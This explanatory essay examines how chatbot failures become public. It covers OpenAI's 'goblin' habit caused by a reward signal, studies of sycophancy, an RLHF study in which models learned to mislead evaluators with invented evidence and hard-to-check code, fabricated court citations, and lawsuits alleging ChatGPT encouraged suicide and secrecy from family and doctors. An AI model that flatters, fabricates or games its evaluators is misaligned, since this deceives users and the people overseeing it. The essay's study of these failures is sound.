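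The instructions for Nerdy did not explain the whole increase, so OpenAI examined the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets. That percentage does not measure how much higher the scores were. Comparing answers to the same task is a sensible method, but it can't separate the effect of the words from that of other features of the answers. The signal may have favoured playful answers in general, which happened to mention goblins more often. Either way, the training would have made goblins more common.

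OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet goblins had become more common in other answers at nearly the same rate. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through recycled answers. After reinforcement learning, some of a model's own answers can become sample answers for *supervised fine-tuning*, a stage in which a model learns to imitate examples. A rewarded answer that mentions goblins may become an example for the next model, which may then mention them in any style. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. It also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but it judged most mentions of frogs legitimate.

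Outsiders can't check most of this explanation, because OpenAI has not released the reward signal or the training data. But it fits well with the fact that GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

### The line in the public file

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. Employees testing the new model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction against them.

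OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and within days users noticed its habit of using words for creatures. Some who had connected it to OpenClaw, a tool that lets AI agents operate a person's computer, found that the model called software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026). Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), a blog post and so a weaker source, reports that an OpenAI engineer answered one such complaint with "I thought we fixed this sorry", and that the evaluation site Arena.ai also found that GPT-5.5 used the creature words more often.

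By Tuesday, April 28, people had also found the instruction, which was in a file that OpenAI had posted on GitHub with the code for a version of Codex. It told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the line appeared twice in the file. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, reasoned that companies keep such instructions as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without this one. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces his post.

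The line was good evidence that OpenAI knew about the habit, but it did not explain the habit. Gizmodo raised the possibility that the animals were hidden markers for detecting attacks on the prompt, but thought it unlikely. Others suspected a publicity stunt, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, denied it. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions on Tuesday night, and published its explanation on Wednesday.

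OpenAI staff had known about the increase since November, and had found the cause and changed the training before anyone outside the company spotted the line. So public attention didn't prompt the investigation, though it probably affected when OpenAI published the results, and perhaps whether it did. In Engadget's view, the company felt it had to respond because so many people were talking about goblins. If OpenAI had put the same line only in ChatGPT's system prompt, which it doesn't publish, outsiders might never have seen it.

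### What makes a company willing to explain

A company can easily be candid about a harmless fault. OpenAI could joke about the goblins, and it published a command that removes the instruction from Codex for anyone who wants them back. The story also reflected well on its researchers, who had solved a puzzle and built new tools for finding similar problems. The flattery was more serious, and OpenAI acknowledged that it raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. But the company had withdrawn the update within days, so by May 2 it could describe the fault as past.

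A company also has to know what caused a failure before it can explain it. OpenAI took about four months to trace the cause of the goblins, even though it could measure that fault by counting a word.

Legal risk is a reason to say less. OpenAI published its two accounts of the flattery before anyone had filed the wrongful-death lawsuits that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. The first came that August, and by the end of November the company faced five. In December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. In their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2025), they cited OpenAI's account of May 2 to show that developers "admit" the dangers of sycophancy, and they copied their definition of sycophancy almost exactly from a passage in that account. Such letters have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive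 Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out, but they can strengthen a later lawsuit.

Court papers have also quoted OpenAI's first explanation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, who died by suicide in July 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. It alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o's constant affirmation to keep people talking and "knew exactly what it was doing", and quotes the company's sentences about short-sighted training as something it "later admitted". The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was describing a mistake, in an update it had withdrawn about two months before Carrier's last conversations. It may still be relevant, since Altman said the version OpenAI went back to was also too flattering. No court has weighed this yet, but a cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude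 that a vaguer post would have given the plaintiffs less to quote.

In their letter, the attorneys general ask developers to log sycophantic and delusional incidents publicly and to disclose the specific changes they make to training data in response. A developer that complied would be publishing the kind of material the attorneys general had just used against OpenAI.

The effect of evidence that users already hold is harder to assess. Users had seen the flattery and the goblins, so it was pointless for OpenAI to deny them. But OpenAI also volunteered that its testers had doubted the April update, which no user could have known. It may have been responding to critics who called its first post thin, or it may have expected employees to talk eventually or simply thought the public should know. Only five weeks after promising to communicate more openly, OpenAI gave the o4-mini update a one-sentence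 notice, but few users seem to have noticed that fault. We would expect this if attention decides how much a company explains, though the o4-mini fault may also have been simpler.

### What two cases can prove

The flattery and goblin cases provide very little evidence about why some public failures get a detailed explanation, because both explanations came from OpenAI and both faults were quick to fix or harmless, with plenty of evidence in users' hands. If those conditions encourage candour, the two cases can't show which matters most, or whether OpenAI would have been as open without them. Legal risk does differ between the cases, since flattery can hurt people and goblins can't, and OpenAI explained both. But it explained the flattery before the lawsuits began, and it has not faced the same choice about a similar fault since.

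Failures at other companies help only a little, because those companies differ from OpenAI in too many ways for a close comparison. In January 2026, users had abundant evidence against X but got almost no explanation, so evidence alone is not enough to produce one. Six months earlier, xAI had explained Grok's antisemitic posts in some detail, so a serious fault does not rule out an explanation.

A better study would start with all the faults a company had traced to a cause and ask which ones it explained in public. Only the company has that list. If nobody had opened the Codex file, OpenAI might not have explained the goblins publicly.

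## Failures that look like good answers

Users noticed the goblins because they were out of place in a report on a software bug. Many chatbot failures are not so obvious. If a man describes a quarrel with his sister and the chatbot wrongly tells him he handled it well, he goes away satisfied and has no reason to post a screenshot.

People miss failures for different reasons. The answer may please them, so they don't want to question it. It may be false on a subject they can't check, as when a chatbot invents a court ruling, gives the wrong dose of a drug or writes code with a hidden fault. Or the answer may serve the user well while the fault lies in something the developer did earlier, such as training the model on people's private data. In all these cases, the share of affected users who recognise the fault, *r* in the formula for published cases, is close to zero.

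### Answers that please

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o flattered so many people, about such silly ideas, that it drew complaints and became a joke. Milder flattery is harder to notice, so those complaints don't show that people can usually tell when a chatbot flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common chatbot flattery is and how it affects people.

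The researchers first tested 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged against all of these posters, but on average the models cleared them in 51% of cases. Tossing a coin would have cleared 50%, so a second test, which used general requests for advice and included a human comparison, is better evidence that the models lean towards the user. In that test, the models endorsed what the person had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The advisers were newspaper-style columnists and the writers of popular Reddit replies, who may be blunter than most people's friends.

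Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on the effects. In one, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves as the person asking, and read an AI answer that either approved of their conduct or blamed them. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

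People who received approval rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet they rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Participants also wrote down their impressions of the chatbot. Those who had talked with the approving version called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as those who had talked with the disapproving one. Nobody asked them directly whether the chatbot was flattering them. Some might have guessed if asked, but few users of a real product are asked that question.

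An important weakness of the experiments is that the comparison chatbot was instructed to find fault with the user. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of approval and blame, and it can't show how far approval alone shifts people's judgement. Nobody established who was really in the right in the live conversations, so some participants who felt vindicated may have been correct. Neither weakness undermines the finding about objectivity, and the first strengthens it, because both chatbots were one-sided by design and people praised both as objective equally often.

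Cheng and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released before the update that caused the outcry, to write the approving answers in their first experiment. That version already judged all four people in the disputes not to be at fault, though the Reddit forum had blamed them. The researchers chose the disputes because the model and the forum disagreed, so these cases don't show how often the model clears people the forum blames.

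### Answers that convince

A person who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who rate a chatbot's answers can only reward what looks right to them, so a model could in principle learn to give answers that look right but are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under a fairly standard training method.

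The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each group assessed answers to 250 questions, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

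After the training, people approved the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task and the reward, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The reading task had two versions with different rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies.

| Task and training reward | Wrong judgements, before | Wrong judgements, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
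|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | | 18.3 points higher |

The reading task had two options, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. In one version, readers who had studied the trained model's arguments were wrong more often than that. According to Wen and colleagues, the model had learned to quote selectively or invent supporting evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, so faulty programs passed the simple tests the students wrote.

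The same results show how training could reduce the number of published failures without reducing the number of failures. In the first version of the reading task, people rejected 59% of the wrong answers before the training and about 35% after it. If users published the same fraction of the errors they spotted, published cases would fall by about 41%, and a company that counted complaints would think its chatbot had improved even though the model was wrong just as often.

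These effects are probably a different size in current products. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The programming reward was also designed to imitate hurried checking. The model earned it by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. When a task has a known right answer, developers can reward correctness directly, which weakens the incentive to bluff. The incentive remains where there is no such answer and training has to rely on human approval, as with most advice.

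Wen's judges were also better placed than most chatbot users. They knew the answer might be wrong, had the passage or a working copy of the program, and earned money for being right. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together has none of these advantages.

### Faults behind the answer

A model can give good answers despite a serious fault in how it was made. If a developer trained it on newspaper articles copied without permission, the newspaper has a complaint even when the reader gets a clear summary of the news. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* whether users think of such faults at all.

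In August 2025 the Carnegie Mellon University researchers surveyed 960 American adults about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 kinds of failure, many based on reported incidents. Each participant saw one scenario. Some read only the situation, such as cooking dinner for a friend with a nut allergy, and described what might go wrong. Others also read about the failure, in this case a recipe containing a cereal with nuts, and judged how likely it was in real life.

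People mostly thought of faults that appear in the text of an answer:

| Failure | Named when imagining what could go wrong | Named when explaining their opinion of AI's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or unsatisfactory output | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Invented information | 26.7% | 15.3% |

Participants rarely mentioned improper data collection, malicious use or a developer's failure to explain what its product can't do, even though the researchers had written scenarios about all of these. In one scenario, Waso recommends a trip because the user hasn't taken one for months, which is true but not something the user has recently mentioned. In another, a user asks for nearby places to visit and gets a real person's name, email address and phone number. Upstream faults sometimes show up in an answer, but few participants expected them to.

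Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they experience directly. One of their results supports this, since people who did not use AI tools mentioned data collection more often than users did, and one described the technology as "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". They may avoid chatbots for that reason, but they did not learn about data collection by using one.

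The survey has limits. About 85% of the participants had used ChatGPT, against 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey, so they were unusually familiar with the subject. Most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which may have discouraged people from imagining users who mean harm. An open question measures what comes to mind first, so someone who wrote about invented facts may also have known how companies gather training data but not thought of it. The categories were also open to dispute. The researchers asked four experts about each scenario, and for three of the 24, at least two of the experts disagreed with the researchers' explanation of the failure.

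Even readers who know that chatbots invent things can't tell which of ten references is false without looking them up. General awareness probably protects people best when it stops them from asking a chatbot. One participant was happy to use AI for recipes, but not for a friend with an allergy, because "It could be life and death."

### Invented court citations

Lawyers are a good test of how far knowledge protects a user, because they are trained to look references up and a false one can end a career.

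In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, complete with quotations. The airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the two lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had also generated the copies. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

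Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began his database of such cases in April 2025. It had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by November 23, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He includes cases in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had invented, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He does not try to count every false citation.

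Most of the people involved are not lawyers. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries in the database involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in Britain, and attributes 64 to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their firms. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 83% of the decisions in one Canadian analysis concerned people representing themselves.

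People without legal training may not know where to check a citation, but lawyers should. The European Court of Human Rights accepted no excuse when it barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients there for two years. Her submissions cited non-existent cases, fictitious paragraphs in real judgments and real cases that contradicted her argument. A "cursory" search of the court's database would have exposed many of the errors, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026). Large organisations make similar mistakes. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, recently apologised for citing fake case law in the High Court, and a judge criticised the law firm Pinsent Masons for citing an insolvency rule that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans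 lawyer over fake cases* (2026).

Tools made for lawyers still have this problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 journal article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that look up documents before answering. Lawyers may even be less careful with these tools, because they have paid for a product that is supposed to be accurate about the law.

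Somebody usually catches an invented case in a court filing, because it is easy to check whether a case exists and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do so. A misleading description of a real case is harder to catch, because somebody has to read and understand the decision. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports on an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, in which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misleading descriptions is probably higher than 26%, because more of them go unnoticed.

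#### Is the problem shrinking?

Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools, and he does not consider invented citations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told her. The Canadian lawyer Tom Macintosh Zheng, who helps run a similar database, warned in March that the known cases were probably a small fraction of the total.

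The fall may be real, but it starts from a high level. American courts produced 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Zheng's Canadian count was still rising in the autumn, with 146 decisions between January and late September, compared with 104 in all of 2025. Judges also rule weeks or months after a filing, and Charlotin keeps adding decisions as he learns of them, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably be higher in a year's time. Better models could also reduce invented cases more than misleading descriptions, which are harder to catch, so the count could fall faster than the harm.

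Nobody can settle the disagreement from these databases, because they contain only the errors that somebody caught. As Vaquill points out, no one knows how many filings went unchallenged.

Judges are supposed to catch these errors, but some have made them. In October 2026 an American appeals court removed a federal judge from a case about teaching in Mississippi's public schools. His court had issued an order that cited a non-existent decision, quoted invented passages of the law at issue and relied on statements by people who did not exist. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI, but called the errors "clerical". Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes this case and that of an Oklahoma judge who admitted using ChatGPT to research an order with two fictitious citations. A false citation in a judge's order is more dangerous than one in a brief, because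 later courts may rely on it.

#### Whose chatbot was it?

The more than two thousand documented failures expose lawyers and litigants far more than the companies that make chatbots. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name the tool. Of those, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and 14 mention Claude. These figures don't show which company's model makes things up the most, because ChatGPT is also the most widely used chatbot.

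Courts have little reason to find out which chatbot produced an error in a filing. The person who signs the filing is responsible for it whatever software she used, so a judge can punish her without knowing who built the model. This is a sensible rule for courts, but it leaves a huge public record of chatbot failures from which nobody can work out any one company's error rate. Developers therefore rarely face a specific accusation to deny.

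### Who can recognise what the user cannot

An opponent who can check the original source is the best detector of a false answer. Courts provide one automatically, and checking software is increasingly available too. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, offers free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A search can show that a case does not exist, but it takes a lawyer who knows the client's situation to see that a real case was the wrong one to cite.

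Few other users have an opponent who checks their work. A pharmacist could correct a wrong dose at once, but only if the patient mentions what the chatbot recommended. A bug may come to light when the program crashes or an attacker finds the security flaw, and by then the programmer may not remember whether she or the model wrote the line.

When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person in it is usually best placed to detect flattery, but she never sees the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers mentioned the other person and her point of view less often. The user could check for flattery by describing the same quarrel from her side in a new conversation. If the chatbot approves of both parties' conduct, its approval is weak evidence that either behaved well. This check takes two minutes, but someone who has just been told he was right has little reason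 to try it.

Even the most sceptical user cannot find upstream faults by asking better questions. These faults may come to light through people with other knowledge, such as a novelist who recognises her own sentences in an answer or an employee who knows which datasets the company bought. When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the potential harms of AI, 48.9% of participants named governments or regulators and 46.7% named the companies. Few named researchers or auditors, although researchers found the flattery and false confidence described here.

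Developers can run the same kinds of tests on their own models before release, and Cheng and colleagues published their test questions partly for this purpose. A company that used them would know how often its chatbot sides with users who are in the wrong. Those users would mostly be pleased with the advice and would not complain, so the company could keep the result to itself without having to deny anything.

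## Failures that stay private or show only in large numbers

Some people who know that a chatbot has harmed them tell nobody, because the conversation was about something they would not discuss with a friend. Others have nothing to report, because each answer they received was reasonable and the fault would appear only if somebody compared thousands of conversations.

### How private conversations come to light

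Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents had not known he was in crisis and found his conversations with ChatGPT when they looked through his phone afterwards, according to WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*. The Independent reports that they spent ten days reading thousands of messages, which went back to September 2024. Adam had first asked ChatGPT for help with schoolwork.

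That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son instructions for suicide, helped him write a note and advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, according to Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, and OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. His parents could count the mentions themselves, but a saved conversation doesn't show which messages the company's software has flagged, so even a parent who had read every line that March would not have known that OpenAI's systems had flagged any of them.

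OpenAI has disputed the cause of the death rather than the existence of the conversations. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT and argued that he had broken terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm, as Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It also claimed he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. Adam may well have been in danger before he used ChatGPT, and a court will have to decide how much it added to that danger. OpenAI's claim that his use was unforeseeable is harder to defend, because a month earlier the company had published an estimate that roughly one user in 670 shows signs of suicidal planning each week.

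OpenAI also complained, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of the chats. That can be a fair objection, since excerpts, like cropped screenshots, can mislead. But OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity, so the public could not check its version against them. In December it added that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision. Matthew Raine had already told US senators, in written answers published as *Questions for the Record* (2025), that OpenAI "should not be able to keep tragedies like Adam's a secret."

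The Raines' suit is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). That month, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a November 2026 round-up, repeats both sides' claims about Adam's death and reports no verdict. OpenAI faced many more suits by then. Eight state attorneys general and four private plaintiffs sued it on October 14 alone, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

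In another case, Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule for stopping it and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern to the chatbot at least 158 times. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was an older one that is no longer available. It had removed that model, GPT-4o, from the consumer product on February 13, the day before her body was found, so reporters can't put her questions to the same product to see whether it repeats the advice. No court has ruled on the case.

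A user with delusions may believe a chatbot answer that reinforces them, and so see nothing to report. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT told him she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. In April 2026 a federal judge let that suit proceed alongside a separate one on behalf of his mother, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

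The person in danger may also have never used the chatbot and so have no log of the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, and that a judge had to order the company to give her lawyers his conversations.

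In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, at her home and at a school. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months earlier, according to one of the lawsuits over the shooting. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened a second one, which the company says it did not know about until after the shooting. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its public relations side overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and called it "absolutely false" that the executive the plaintiffs blame was involved. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the flagged conversations and the record of the decision are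 in OpenAI's files. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in November that the court should not hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to warn of threats.

### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

Lawsuits show that such conversations happen, but not how often. The best public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after the Raines sued. It estimated that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, though the categories overlap. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users at the time, this meant roughly 560,000 people with possible signs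 of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. No outsider could have produced these estimates, because they require access to the conversations and a count of users.

OpenAI warned that the numbers were rough and might change materially, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide, and that software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 2,000 wrongly, for a total of more than twice the true number. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false alarms to catch enough real cases. It doesn't explain how far it corrected its percentages for false alarms.

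A more serious gap is that these figures estimate how many users are in distress, but not how often ChatGPT answers them badly. OpenAI estimated that its newest model gave unsatisfactory responses 65% less often than before in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not publish the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI did publish scores on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide, where the new model behaved as intended in 91% of cases and its predecessor in 77%. It cautioned that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use.

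Even OpenAI's own software can miss a crisis. The company has written that some risk "only becomes clear over time", because the signs may be spread across many messages in an otherwise ordinary conversation.

### A fault that no single answer shows

An *aggregate failure* is a failure that shows only when many conversations are compared. It can affect far more people than a shocking answer while attracting much less attention.

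Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day. A shocking answer that occurs once in 10 million conversations will appear 100 times a day. If one in 100 of the people who see it posts it, about one example a day will reach the internet, and any of them may start a scandal.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a chatbot's conversations is about whether to repair an old car or buy a new one. When the choice is close, the chatbot used to recommend buying half the time, but after an update it does so 52% of the time. Across a million such close cases a day, that adds 20,000 recommendations to buy. Each is defensible, and a driver who gets one has no reason to complain.

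To detect the change, somebody has to compare enough answers from before and after the update to rule out chance. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed in each group is

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

Here *p* is 0.50 and *q* is 0.52, the two rates of recommending a new car. The value of *a* is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed (the significance level). The value of *b* is 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (its power). So

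*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2500 + 0.2496) ÷ 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

The comparison needs about 9,800 conversations from before the update and as many from after it. Detecting a difference of one percentage point instead of two would take about four times as many, or about 39,200 in each group, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

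The company would collect 9,800 new conversations about cars in less than 15 minutes and could take the rest from last month's logs. Users would struggle to do the same by pooling their conversations, because they ask about different cars and the people who volunteer their answers may not be typical. A researcher could put the same questions to the model about 19,600 times through its programming interface, which is feasible, but she would first have to suspect that the chatbot was pushing new cars. If she checked 100 subjects without a specific suspicion, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about five false discoveries. To keep the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, she would need a stricter test, with about 23,300 conversations in each group, or nearly 4.7 million in all. The interface also might not reproduce the consumer product's hidden instructions, which could have caused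 the change.

### What goes viral

Dai and colleagues argue that social media reveals only faults that are "amenable to virality", such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. They suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter worked as a crude vote, showing OpenAI that many people had experienced the flattery and agreed it was a problem.

They contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time, which described severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. Many of the crises had lasted for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. Major magazines reported on the threads, but OpenAI did not respond as decisively. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that delusions are probably a harder problem, since the company could stop the flattery by restoring an older model. They speculate that the format also mattered, because Reddit threads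 and magazine features tell individual stories, which are less persuasive evidence of a pattern.

They also state, in the June 2026 version of their paper, that no OpenAI blog post explicitly addresses the delusions. That is out of date, because OpenAI described training ChatGPT not to affirm delusional beliefs in a post in October 2025. But OpenAI didn't discuss the cases in the Reddit threads or explain what caused them in that post, so it has still been less open about the delusions than about the flattery.

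Their remedy is *aggregated individual reporting*, a system with three components:

1. **Individual reporting.** People affected by an AI system, who may include users' relatives, report specific experiences that seem wrong to them.
2. **Aggregation for evaluation.** The organisation that runs the reporting system combines the reports over time to find patterns in the AI system's behaviour.
3. **Action that depends on the evaluation.** Certain patterns lead the organisation to act. A developer might withdraw a model, and an outside group might go to the press or to court.

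American vaccine monitoring is the model for detecting failures that show only in large numbers. The government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects reports of possible side effects and is used to find those reported unusually often for a particular vaccine. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was limited to younger men. By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which have to answer them. Academics have found problematic patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from such patterns.

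Combining people's experiences can make them harder to dismiss. FairFare, a tool that collects data on what ride-hailing drivers earn, helped drivers organise and contributed to new legislation. The Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to collect volunteers' reports of YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, especially for people who don't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

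Dai and colleagues concede that reporting systems have several weaknesses. People may coordinate false reports or not know that they can report. A developer that collects reports about its own product can ignore them or keep the findings private, while an independent group has little information beyond the reports, no power over the product and often no lasting funding. The UberCheats browser extension, which the paper mentions as a well-regarded example, no longer exists. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no such system is in mainstream use for AI.

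A limit they discuss less is that people file reports only when they think something has gone wrong. The system should work well for faults that annoy or frighten people but don't make a good post. Drivers who got sensible advice to buy a new car, however, would never file a report, so the 52% in the example would stay hidden. Relatives' reports might help with private harm, but only if the relatives know about the conversation, and the Raines found out after their son had died.

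### Other ways to gather cases

The table shows how several existing methods of collecting chatbot failures would probably handle a private crisis like Adam Raine's and the small change in the car advice.

| Method | What it collects | A private crisis | A change from 50% to 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Mostly news reports | Only after the press reports it | Very unlikely |
| Complaints to a regulator | Whatever people choose to write | Only if the user or a relative complains | Very unlikely |
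| User-audit tool | Volunteers' deliberate tests | Unlikely, since it developed over months | Possible, if volunteers suspect it and run enough tests |
| Analysis of usage logs | The conversations themselves | Possible while it is happening | Possible within minutes, if the developer looks |

Incident databases make known cases easier to find. The AI Incident Database lets the public submit incidents, and the OECD's monitor gathers headlines from around the world. The AI Incident Database's entry on Adam Raine includes OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* among its reports. But these collections mostly record events already in the news in which some AI system played a part. Dai and colleagues cite New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The harm there came from the police's decision to use the software, not from an error by the software. Counting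 such entries shows roughly how often the press covers each kind of harm, but not how often any one chatbot fails.

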